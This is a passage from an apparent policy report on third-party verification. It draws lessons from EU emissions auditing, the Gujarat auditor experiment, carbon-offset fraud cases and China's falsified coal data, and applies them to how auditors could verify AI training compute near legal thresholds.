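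Before accepting a job, the verifier checks that its accreditation covers this kind of plant and that it has the right staff, and it estimates how many hours the work will take. The contract must let it charge for extra hours if it finds errors or if the operator's data systems are more complicated than expected. Under a fixed fee, the verifier would lose money whenever it followed up a suspicious figure.

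The verifier then carries out a strategic analysis, a first look at how large and complicated the task is. It reads the permit, the monitoring plan, and the operator's risk assessment and correspondence with the regulator. If another verifier did the job the previous year, it also reads that verifier's report. It checks that the operator is using the latest approved version of the monitoring plan.

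Next comes the risk analysis, which decides where to look hardest. Inherent risk (*IR*) is the chance of a material error before any controls. Control risk (*CR*) is the chance that the operator's controls fail to catch it, and detection risk (*DR*) is the chance that the verifier misses it too. The regulation says only that the overall verification risk (*VR*) is a function of these, but auditors often multiply them:

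$$VR = IR \times CR \times DR$$

Suppose the verifier puts the inherent risk for the gas data at 50% and wants an overall risk of no more than 2%. If the operator's controls miss a fifth of errors, the verifier can accept a detection risk of 20%. If they miss four-fifths, it can accept only 5% and must test much more data. These percentages are judgements, so the formula is mainly useful for showing that weak controls at the plant mean more work for the verifier.

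The verifier can check a sample of the data if the risk analysis justifies it, but sampling alone can miss rare errors. If ten of a year's 365 daily readings are wrong, a random sample of 30 days has a 42% chance of missing all ten, and even a sample of 100 days has a 4% chance. Verifiers therefore also look for trends and outliers in the whole data set. At this power station, recorded gas consumption fell by about half in November while electricity output hardly changed. The verifier asks for an explanation, traces the readings back to the meter, and finds the missing 20,000 tonnes by comparing the readings with the gas supplier's invoices.

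During the site visit, the verifier inspects the meters, interviews staff and checks that the plan includes every source of emissions. It can skip the visit at some simple plants, such as smaller ones that burn only natural gas, if it can access all the data remotely. The regulator normally has to agree to this. But the verifier must always visit a plant the first time it verifies the plant's emissions, after a significant change to the monitoring plan, or if it did not visit in either of the previous two years.

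The operator must correct every misstatement that the verifier points out, whatever its size. Once the operator has added the missing gas to its report, the verifier marks the error as resolved. A reviewer who took no part in the verification then checks that the evidence in the file supports the verifier's conclusion. The reviewer must be qualified to lead such an audit, and the verifier cannot outsource the review.

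Finally, the verifier gives one of four opinions:

- The report is satisfactory.
- The report contains material misstatements that the operator has not corrected.
- The verifier could not obtain enough evidence, for instance because data were missing or the regulator had not approved the monitoring plan.
- Breaches of the monitoring plan make the data too unclear to judge.

A satisfactory report can still contain small uncorrected errors, which the verifier must list. The verifier also recommends improvements to the operator's monitoring, and the following year's verifier checks whether the operator has made them.

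### Wrong figures and broken procedures

A breach of the permit or the approved monitoring plan is called a non-conformity, and it can occur without any misstatement. If the plan requires a second employee to check the gas readings every week and nobody did so in August, the operator has breached the plan even if every reading was right. An operator can also follow the plan exactly and still mistype a number. The verifier has to work out whether each uncorrected breach affected the reported emissions.

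The plan itself may also break the rules. If a verifier finds that an operator is not complying with the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation, it must say so in its report, even if the regulator approved the plan. This provides a modest check on the regulator as well as the operator.

Measurement uncertainty within the limits of the approved tier does not count as a misstatement. If a gas meter has to be accurate to within 1.5%, a deviation of 1% is not a misstatement.

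Auditors in other fields often give limited assurance instead of reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they do less testing, rely more on interviews and comparisons, and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest that the report was wrong. A verifier in the EU ETS has to give reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to state that the report is free from material misstatement. In the example, a verifier giving limited assurance might have accepted a plausible explanation for the drop in gas consumption without looking at the invoices.

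### When a small error is material

The current text on EUR-Lex (2025) sets the materiality level at 5% of reported emissions for installations in categories A and B, and at 2% for category C, the largest emitters. For the power station that reports 480,000 tonnes, the level is 24,000 tonnes, so the missing 20,000 tonnes are below it, although they are worth €1.4 million.

An operator has to correct any error the verifier finds, so it can't treat this 5% as free emissions. The verifier has to add up any errors left uncorrected, and may treat an error below the level as material because of its nature or the circumstances. For example, if the operator of the power station refused to add the missing gas after seeing the invoices, the verifier would have good reason to refuse a satisfactory opinion.

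The definition also covers any misstatement that could affect how the regulator treats the report. Suppose a plant reports 24,800 tonnes but emitted 25,100. The error is only 1.2%, but it could let the plant use an exemption for emitters below 25,000 tonnes.

These safeguards work only for errors the verifier finds. The verifier also uses the materiality level to decide how much data to test, so an operator that deliberately understates its emissions by less than 5% is less likely to be caught. I also would not read the level as proof that verified emissions are accurate to within 5%, since reasonable assurance leaves some risk of a larger error.

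### How a verifier gets accredited

Each member state normally has one national accreditation body, which must be independent of the verifiers and the emissions regulator. It assesses verifiers against the regulation and ISO 14065, an international standard for organisations that check environmental claims. The standard covers matters such as management, staff competence, confidentiality and complaints.

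The accreditation certificate lists the industries in which the verifier may work, with separate scopes for oil refining, pulp and paper, aviation and about a dozen other groups of activities. A verifier accredited only for cement and glass cannot verify the emissions of an aluminium smelter, which emits perfluorocarbons as well as CO2.

An auditor needs to know the law, how to audit data and computer systems, and how plants in the relevant industry monitor their emissions. The verifier has to test its own staff against written criteria, and a qualified evaluator has to watch its auditors work on site. The accreditation body then assesses the verifier by visiting its offices, reading a sample of past files and accompanying staff on a real verification (a witnessed audit).

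The accreditation body repeats these checks every year and fully reassesses the verifier before its certificate expires, which takes at most five years. It must suspend a verifier's accreditation or narrow its scope for a serious or repeated breach. It must withdraw accreditation if the verifier intentionally gave false information or a manager or auditor is guilty of fraud. A public database lists these sanctions.

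Member states have to accept verifiers accredited in other member states, so a lax accreditation body in one country could weaken checks in all of them. To prevent this, the bodies evaluate each other through an association called European co-operation for Accreditation.

Auditors in a witnessed audit know they are being watched, so the audit shows whether a verifier can do the job properly, but not whether it does so when alone with a client.

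### Independence and rotation

A verifier may not own, belong to or share managers with an operator whose report it checks. It must also be independent of firms that trade allowances. It may not verify a report if it helped write the monitoring plan or build the monitoring system, because it would then be checking its own work. The same ban applies if a consultancy closely connected to the verifier gave that help.

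A lead auditor who has verified the same installation for five consecutive years must take a three-year break from it. For an airline, the limit is six annual verifications. These limits apply to the individual rather than the firm, so a verifier with two lead auditors could keep the same client indefinitely by alternating them, although it must consider the risk to its impartiality each year.

California's emissions rules are stricter on this point. After six consecutive years, an emitter must change both its verification firm and the individual verifiers, and it can't rehire them for at least three years. The state's Air Resources Board also reviews possible conflicts of interest before the work starts. The risk is high, and the verifier can't do the job, if within the previous five years the two firms shared senior managers or the verifier helped design the emitter's emissions inventory.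 The risk is normally low if any other services the verifier provided cost less than 20% of the verification fee. For cases in between, the verifier needs a plan to reduce the conflict.

### Accrediting verifiers of training compute

The EU divides its scopes by industry because cement works and smelters produce emissions in different ways. Large training runs have more in common with one another, so it would make more sense to divide compute scopes by skill:

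| Scope | What the verifier must establish | Possible practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster operations | How many chips worked on the run, and for how long | Find missing hours in altered logs |
| Training software | Utilisation, number format and the amount of recomputation | Calculate utilisation from the counters on the chips |
| Model architecture | Active parameters, tokens processed and earlier jobs that count towards the total | Calculate the total for a mixture-of-experts model with several phases of training |

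A run close to a threshold would need all three. A small verifier could bring in outside specialists, as the EU allows, if its lead auditor directed their work and took responsibility for it.

An accreditation body could test compute verifiers against a known right answer, which is impossible with a power station because its true emissions are always somewhat uncertain. The body could train a small model, record the exact number of operations, and then plant mistakes in copies of the logs, such as idle time deducted twice in one copy and the wrong peak rate in another. Every candidate could work on the same files.

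Witnessed audits would be harder to arrange. Few runs come close to the legal thresholds, and a developer that already worries about showing its code to a verifier would have to admit an assessor too. The assessor could instead watch the verifier check a university's run of 10^22 FLOP, which involves similar logs and formulas. But a small cluster has far fewer failed chips and restarts than one with 16,000 chips, so a successful audit of the university's run would not fully show that the verifier could handle a larger one.

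Finding enough qualified verifiers may be the hardest part. Many of the people who can measure utilisation across thousands of chips work for AI developers, cloud companies or chip makers, all of which have an interest in the result. The most promising alternatives are national supercomputing centres and universities, whose staff run large clusters and measure how they perform. Dünnenberger and colleagues advise governments setting up a carbon market to secure enough competent verifiers and build on existing accreditation bodies. A compute regulator could follow both pieces of advice, but accreditation cannot create expertise, and there is very little outside the industry.

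Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. If California's five-year period applied to any past employment, a former engineer could not audit their old employer for five years, and their knowledge of its systems would be out of date long before then. A more practical rule might let former employees audit other developers once they had sold their shares in their former employer. Auditors would also have to rotate more often than in the EU ETS. OpenAI released GPT-4, probably one of the first models above 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, so a five-year limit starting then would not yet have forced a change of auditor.

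Some of the auditors could come from export-control enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors, accredited by the US export-control agency, inspect data centres and check chip serial numbers. No such accreditation system exists yet, but auditors who did this work would already have much of the experience needed for the cluster operations scope.

Verifiers would also have to expect deception. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to replace servers that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present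 and testing whether the equipment works. A visit to an AI cluster should include both checks, because a verifier who only counts labels cannot tell what the chips are doing.

### Materiality near a compute threshold

A 5% materiality level would allow errors of up to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in the report for the invented run. If the developer had understated the compute by that much, the corrected figure would be 9.29 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold of 10^25, so ignoring the error would not change the developer's duties. For a run reported at 9.8 × 10^24, however, a 5% understatement would put the corrected figure at 1.03 × 10^25, and the verifier could miss that the run had crossed the threshold.

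Measurement uncertainty makes 5% inadequate even for the invented run. In emissions verification, permitted uncertainty does not count as a misstatement, so the two can add up. If the developer's method is accurate to within 10% and its report also contains a 5% understatement, the true figure could be as high as 1.02 × 10^25. To rule out a crossing, the verifier needs the misstatement *m*, as a share of the reported figure, to satisfy

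$$m < \frac{T}{C \times (1 + u)} - 1$$

where *T* is the threshold, *C* the reported compute and *u* the margin of error. With a 10% margin, the results are:

| Reported compute (FLOP) | Distance to the threshold | Misstatement must be smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 100% | 82% |
| 8.85 × 10^24 (the invented run) | 13% | 2.7% |
| 9.8 × 10^24 | 2% | No value is small enough |

Checking the records for the run in the last row more carefully would not help unless the developer first used a more accurate method. The developer could instead accept that the threshold applies.

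A test based on a run's distance from a threshold fits the EU's definition of a material misstatement, which includes errors that could change how the regulator treats a report. It should not completely replace a percentage limit, because another company may build on the model and carry the error into its own total. If a seller reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 7 × 10^24, and the buyer adds 4 × 10^24, the buyer will calculate a total of 9 × 10^24 instead of 1.1 × 10^25. A regulator could keep 5% as the upper limit and reduce it for runs close to a threshold.

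The verifier would also have to assess forecasts, because a developer may have to notify the Commission before a run starts. Verification applies only to operations that have already happened, but ISO 14065 also covers a separate activity called validation, in which an auditor judges whether the assumptions behind a forecast are reasonable. A compute verifier could validate the planned number of chips, running time and utilisation before the run, and verify the actual figures afterwards.

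### AI auditors in late 2026

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. According to Ramos, the governor's office describes them as the first standards in the United States for independent audits of AI. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

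The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the registry bill, describes an enrolment process run by the state's Government Operations Agency and minimum standards for audits under other state laws. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-generated summary of a pre-signing version, also lists a ban on conflicts of interest and a procedure for reporting misconduct. This kind of enrolment could keep out auditors with obvious conflicts, but watching auditors carry out an audit is a better test of their competence.

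In that earlier form, AB 1405 regulated auditors but did not specify what they had to audit. SB 53, the California law with the 10^26 threshold, does not require an independent check of a developer's compute. An organisation assessing compliance under SB 813 might still need that compute figure to decide whether SB 53 applied, so the new framework could lead to compute audits without requiring them.

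Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028, but it is unclear whether these would cover compute figures. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes an external auditor and focuses on companies' internal controls. An auditor could examine how a company records its compute as one of those controls without giving an opinion on the total for a particular model.

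A more detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026), calls for independent auditors, given access to confidential information, to check developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest comes from short audits with limited access, and the highest from continuous checks that should hold up even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal is not mainly about training compute, but auditors with the access required for the higher levels could also inspect the logs behind a compute figure.

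A law that requires audits only above a compute threshold would exempt developers who report figures just below it, and those figures most need checking. The developer of the invented run could report 8.85 × 10^24 FLOP and avoid an audit, whether or not the figure was true. For the EU threshold, verification would have to start lower, perhaps at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer whose run exceeded the EU threshold would then have to hide more than half of the run's compute to avoid verification.

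## Verifiers paid by the firms they check

An EU verifier may not share owners or managers with the operator whose report it checks, but the operator still pays its bill. Most auditors of company accounts and environmental rules work on similar terms. Critics argue that this makes auditors lenient, for the following reasons:

1. The client chooses its verifier.
2. The client pays the verifier and can replace it.
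3. The client gains from a favourable opinion.
4. Clients find out which verifiers are strict, so strict verifiers lose work to lenient ones.
5. Regulators rarely catch a verifier that was too lenient.

If all five are true, verifiers' opinions will drift towards what clients want, even if nobody pays a bribe. An honest verifier may lose business to one that charges less because it asks fewer questions.

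Accreditation is meant to deal with the last point. A verifier that cared only about money would approve a false report when

$$G > q \times V$$

Here *G* is the value of keeping the client, *q* is the probability that someone discovers the false approval, and *V* is what the verifier would then lose. Suppose the verifier would lose its accreditation and all *n* of its clients, each worth *G*. Then *V* equals *nG*, and a false approval is profitable whenever *q* is less than 1/*n*. A 2% chance of discovery would be enough to deter a verifier with 50 clients, but a verifier with four clients would need a 25% chance. Few developers train models near the legal thresholds, so a verifier specializing in training compute would probably have only a few clients.

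### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of this argument comes from Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how auditors of industrial plants were chosen and paid, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

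The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disbar auditors that cheated, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants under this system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors presumably often skipped some measurements.

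The study covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The colleges did not compete for these audits.
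- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in their boiler stacks, but the colleges found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

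| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Better firms joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

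Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. More accurate audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had been unwilling to cut off a plant's electricity.

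The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced several changes together. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. If a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep looking for a lenient one. A plant could also bribe an auditor assigned by the regulator if nobody repeated the auditor's readings.

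The Gujarat results also don't show how lenient EU verifiers are, because Gujarat's regulator gave audit reports little more than a formal review, while EU accreditation bodies inspect verifiers every year. But Gujarat's pollution limits resemble a compute threshold in one respect, because a firm only needs to appear slightly below the line. A compute regulator should look for similar bunching just below 10^25 FLOP, although with so few training runs, any bunching could easily be a coincidence.

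Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. In 2025, India's environment ministry issued national rules that also provide for random assignment. The rules left fees, payment and the method of assignment to later guidelines, according to Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Policy Circle's commentary, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, recommends pooled fees, so that a firm does not pay its auditor directly, and repeat audits by the regulator.

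### Studies of offset credits

The owners of carbon offset projects usually hire their own verifiers too, and several studies have found that most of the resulting credits did not represent real emission reductions. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 projects in six countries that earned credits for slowing deforestation. It compared each with similar forest elsewhere and found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation.

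Eighteen of these projects had published enough about their baselines for a closer analysis, according to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). The University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation* reports that only 5.4 million of a potential 89 million credits, or 6%, corresponded to additional reductions. Verra, which had certified the projects, questioned the study's method but accepted that there was room for improvement.

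Probst, Toetzke and Kontoleon (2024) looked at more kinds of project in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar activities that had not earned credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then. Less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions, but the share varied widely:

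| Type of project | Credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, a gas used in electrical equipment | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of forest projects, covering 52 in 12 countries. It found some benefit alongside continued over-crediting.

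### Lenient verifiers and unobservable baselines

It would be a mistake to blame all of this on verifiers. A forest project earns credits for the difference between its baseline, *B*, and its actual emissions, *E*:

$$\text{Credits} = B - E$$

Suppose the owner predicts that 1,000 hectares of forest would be lost without the project, and 400 hectares are lost with it. If each hectare stores carbon equivalent to 400 tonnes of CO2, the project earns 240,000 credits. But if losses in similar forest elsewhere suggest that only 450 hectares would have been lost without the project, just 20,000 of those credits represent avoided emissions.

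Even if a verifier used satellite images to confirm the loss of 400 hectares exactly, the project would still receive 220,000 credits too many. West and colleagues attribute the shortfall they found to this kind of error. The project owners had fixed their baselines in advance, and the control areas later lost much less forest than the baselines predicted.

A lenient verifier can cause a different error, such as accepting a claim that only 300 hectares were lost when the images show 400. Anyone with the images could discover that error. But the two causes overlap, because a strict verifier might also reject a baseline that looked too convenient. The studies therefore can't show how much over-crediting is due to leniency.

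The remedies also differ. Third World Network notes that under a method published in November 2023, Verra itself manages the process of setting baselines for forest projects. This could reduce exaggerated baselines even if project owners still chose and paid their verifiers. A verifier paid from a central fund still could not observe what would have happened without the project.

Training compute has no such baseline, so the low percentages for offsets are a poor guide to how compute audits would turn out, and the Gujarat results are more relevant.

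A compute verifier would still have room to be lenient. It would have to decide whether to believe a developer's claim that a quarter of its operations were recomputation, or that one long job was a failed experiment. A verifier that wanted to keep its client might accept such claims too readily, even if it counted every chip correctly.

### Suspensions and prosecutions

Some offset cases concern things a verifier could have checked. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations offset scheme, project developers hired verifiers accredited by a UN board. The board suspended DNV in 2008, SGS in 2009 and TÜV SÜD in 2010 after it found faults in their procedures. DNV and SGS were among the largest verifiers in the scheme, and both regained their accreditation within a few months. The suspensions show that an accreditation body can act against large firms, though faulty procedures don't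 prove that a verifier favoured its clients.

In October 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced criminal charges against Kenneth Newcombe and Tridip Goswami, two former executives of the project developer C-Quest Capital (*U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*). The company had earned carbon credits for cookstoves in Africa, and prosecutors allege that the two men manipulated data to obtain credits worth tens of millions of dollars. OPIS's *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives* reports that another executive, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty to three fraud charges, while Newcombe denied the charges he faced. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, sued Newcombe and settled with the company and Steele in its first fraud cases over voluntary carbon credits (CFTC 2024).

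The C-Quest charges are against people who supplied data, not those who verified it. If the allegations are true, even a verifier with no financial tie to the company could have been deceived. An independent compute verifier could be deceived by falsified logs in the same way.

In Germany, prosecutors are investigating the verifiers. German rules let oil companies meet part of their climate obligations with certificates for upstream emission reductions, which are cuts in emissions from producing oil and gas. In 2024 the federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, began to re-examine 40 of the 69 projects it had approved in China, which German inspection bodies had verified. The broadcaster ZDF claimed that more than a quarter of the projects were fake and estimated the suspected fraud at over €600 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany suspects serious environmental crime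 in Chinese CO2 reduction projects*.

A Bundestag paper lists searches at three inspection bodies: Verico SCE, Müller-BBM Cert Umweltgutachter and TÜV Rheinland Energy & Environment. Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 of their managers and employees on suspicion of joint commercial fraud. They are suspected of deceiving Umweltbundesamt about whether some projects existed or qualified for the scheme, according to the agency's *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*. An investigation does not establish guilt, and the inspection bodies may themselves have been deceived.

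In September 2024 the agency refused certificates for eight projects because it had found serious legal and technical inconsistencies in seven and the eighth had started too early. Insurance Journal's *Germany Cracks Down on China Green Fraud in Deepening Scandal* (2024) quotes the agency's president, who saw the refusal of on-site inspections as a strong sign that project sponsors could not or would not meet their obligations. The government also stopped registering new projects.

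If prosecutors prove their suspicions, the German case will be much closer to Gujarat than to the forest studies, because a verifier doesn't need a baseline to check whether a project exists. A compute verifier could fail in the same way by approving logs from a cluster it never visited.

### Why clients might still pay

When firms pay their own verifiers, the public budget doesn't bear the cost, and competition between verifiers can hold fees down. However, a levy on developers would also spare taxpayers, and in Gujarat competition pushed fees below the cost of taking the measurements.

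A client may also choose a verifier because the verifier already knows its systems. This matters for training runs, since a new verifier might need weeks to understand a developer's software. Duflo and colleagues accept that assigning an auditor for more than a year may be better where learning about a client is expensive. The regulator, rather than the client, could still make these longer appointments.

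Reputation might keep verifiers honest if someone values a strict opinion. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to work better in markets with few audit firms. But they add that such markets in the United States have not reliably produced accurate reports without regulatory oversight. A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold has little reason to pay extra for a strict verifier unless its investors or customers demand one.

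Secrecy gives developers a better reason to object. A compute verifier would see the model's architecture, training code and possibly the methods that give the developer an advantage over its competitors. The developer could reasonably ask the regulator to exclude a verifier with links to a competitor, and give its reasons, without having the right to choose its own verifier.

### Appointing verifiers when there are only a few

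Suppose there are four accredited compute verifiers and ten reports to check each year. If one verifier recently employed a developer's head of infrastructure and another advises that developer on security, these conflicts of interest leave only two that can check its report. Choosing between those two at random would stop the developer from rejecting the stricter one, but both would expect to be assigned to the developer again soon.

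The developer could still reward a lenient verifier in other ways, for instance by hiring it to evaluate the developer's models. The regulator should therefore bar compute verifiers from selling other services to any AI developer, including those they don't currently audit. However, this would discourage some qualified firms from applying.

With so few verifiers, the advantage of random assignment is that neither the developer nor the regulator can influence the choice. A regulator could get most of that advantage by appointing a verifier for three years, publishing its reasons, and not letting the developer dismiss the verifier. Random assignment is more valuable where the regulator might favour a particular verifier.

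A government can also have an interest in lenient verification. Dünnenberger and colleagues report that provincial authorities in China choose and pay the agencies that verify emissions, a check that proved necessary after consultants colluded with emitters to falsify data. Emitters therefore don't control the verifiers' income, but a province may want its factories to prosper. Similarly, a government that hopes to build up a national AI company might appoint a verifier that asks few questions. An appointing body separate from the ministry that promotes the industry would reduce this risk.

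### Paying from a levy

A levy on developers could fund the verifiers, but its design would affect what developers report. Charging per operation would recreate the operator's motive to understate every unit. A fee charged only above the threshold would give developers more reason to stay below it. A fee based on revenue would avoid both problems.

The amount need not be large. If each report took 500 hours to verify at €200 an hour, ten reports would cost €1 million, and repeating half of the audits would add €500,000. Ten developers sharing the total equally would each pay €150,000. By comparison, the hypothetical 16-day run used 6.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about €12 million at an assumed €2 per chip-hour.

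The fund should pay for extra hours when a verifier needs to follow up a suspicious figure. Gujarat combined its flat fee with repeat readings and pay for accuracy, but the flat fee alone would have rewarded auditors for finishing quickly. The regulator would have to approve the extra hours, since neither the verifier nor the developer would pay for them.

### Repeat audits, penalties and rotation

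Gujarat's 20% rate of repeat readings would be too low for compute. A verifier with two reports a year would have a 64% chance of avoiding a repeat audit all year. By the earlier calculation, deterring a verifier that depended on four equal clients would take more than a 25% chance of discovery, so a 20% rate would be too low even if every repeat audit exposed every false approval. The regulator could instead repeat half of all audits, and every audit of a run just below a threshold.

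The second verifier should not know what the first concluded. It could also work from the same records, whereas Gujarat's colleges had to measure pollution that might have changed since the auditor's visit. Alberta already pays verifiers to recheck a small sample of emissions reports chosen for their risk, and Dünnenberger and colleagues report that this has helped correct errors that the first check missed. Staff at public supercomputing centres could repeat compute audits if they did not compete for the original ones. But both verifiers might accept logs that the developer had falsified.

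A regulator could also secretly plant errors, like those in the accreditation test, in the logs for a real audit. But it would need the developer's help, and the developer could warn the verifier.

Verifiers would be harder to hold liable for negligent opinions than financial auditors, because investors can point to the money they lost. Few people could show that they lost money because a developer understated its compute, so a regulator would probably have to rely on fines. If a client is worth €500,000 to a verifier and the chance of discovery is 50%, the fine must exceed €1 million to deter the verifier. But a very high fine could drive honest verifiers out of a market that already has too few. Threatening to withdraw accreditation is also less effective when the regulator has nobody to replace the firm.

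Rotating verifiers would achieve little on its own. Gujarat limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but auditors still reported false readings because a firm that had to leave one plant wanted work from the next. If developers choose the replacement, rotation gives them more chances to find a lenient verifier. Rotation is more useful when the regulator appoints each new verifier, because it can keep verifiers from becoming too close to a developer. If only one or two firms qualify, however, rotation and random assignment would make little difference, and the regulator would do better to employ the auditors itself.

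## Falsified emissions data and how it was found

China opened its national emissions trading system in July 2021. Eight months later, its environment ministry publicly accused four firms of forging emissions data or approving data that others had forged. Provincial governments had hired the verifiers, so pressure from paying clients can't fully explain the approvals.

### Why power companies forged coal tests

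China gives each power plant allowances in proportion to the electricity and heat it produces. A plant that emits more per unit than the benchmark has to buy allowances, and a plant that emits less can sell some. For a coal plant, the calculation is

$$\text{Emissions} = E \times CC \times OF \times \frac{44}{12}$$

*E* is the energy in the coal, *CC* is the carbon per unit of energy, and *OF* is the share of the carbon that burns. The fraction converts carbon to CO2. To use its own value for *CC*, an operator had to have its coal sampled and tested every month. Otherwise it had to use a default of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule (tC/GJ), according to S&P Global's *China carbon market still needs to enhance top-level design, roadmap* (2022). That is about 30% higher than the 0.0258 that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lists for ordinary bituminous coal.

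Suppose a plant burns coal containing 30 million gigajoules a year, with a true carbon content of 0.027 tC/GJ, and receives three million allowances. If all the carbon burns and an allowance costs CNY 50, close to the price when trading began, the results are:

| Carbon content used (tC/GJ) | Calculated emissions (tonnes) | Allowances | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03356 (default) | 3.69 million | 692,000 short | Pays CNY 34.6 million |
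| 0.027 (true) | 2.97 million | 30,000 spare | Earns CNY 1.5 million |
| 0.025 (forged) | 2.75 million | 250,000 spare | Earns CNY 12.5 million |

Replacing the default value with the forged one lowers the plant's reported emissions by about 942,000 tonnes, which is worth CNY 47.1 million. Only 220,000 of those tonnes are real emissions. The rest is the extra amount that would have been added because the plant did not test its coal.

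The timing increased the temptation to falsify results. The first compliance period ran from July to December 2021 but covered companies' emissions from 2019 and 2020. An operator that hadn't kept coal samples from those years could no longer test that coal, so it had to accept the default value or invent a result.

S&P Global's explanation of the fraud draws on a report by SinoCarbon, a consultancy that was one of the four accused firms and so had a reason to blame the rules. But the arithmetic supports the explanation, and the ministry lowered the default three months after naming the firms.

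### From Inner Mongolia to the March 2022 list

The first public case came two weeks before trading began. On 2 July 2021, Carbon Pulse's *Municipal govt confirms company caught falsifying China ETS data* (2021) reported that the city of Wuhai in Inner Mongolia had released documents about a company that provincial authorities had punished for falsifying data. According to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*, the ministry paid closer attention to data quality because of reports that month about the consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou, which had helped companies manipulate their figures.

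China Policy's *cracking down on carbon cowboys* describes an Inner Mongolian power plant, possibly the same one, that underreported its emissions by about two million tonnes, worth CNY 100 million in allowances. Once caught, the plant had to pay for the allowances, but gaps in the law spared it any extra penalty, so it was no worse off than if it had reported honestly.

From October to December 2021, the ministry sent 31 inspection teams around the country. They sampled and tested coal, checked production data, and compared companies' reporting forms with the records behind them, as Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data* recounts. On 14 March 2022 the ministry named four firms. S&P Global (2022) gives the fullest account of the accusations:

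| Firm | Role | What the ministry said it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongtan Nengtou | Consultant to power companies | Altered and forged coal test reports, and advised clients without old samples to prepare fake ones |
| Liaoning Dongmei | Testing laboratory | Issued monthly carbon tests with false dates for coal that clients had submitted in batches |
| SinoCarbon | Verifier | Ignored fraudulent tests and statistical errors, and had reports signed by people who had not done the verification |
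| Qingdao Xinuo | Verifier | Walked around sites taking pictures, and claimed to have checked original coal records that did not exist |

Zhongtan Nengtou had promised in its contract to turn clients' losses on allowances into profits. The ministry identified one client, Inner Mongolia Erdos High-tech Materials, whose reports the consultancy had altered. SinoCarbon replied that quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that companies had deceived it with false documents. The other three did not respond to S&P Global's questions.

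### What gave the forgeries away

Most of the published findings are contradictions between records:

- Liaoning Dongmei's reports implied that coal had arrived every month, but clients had delivered it in batches.
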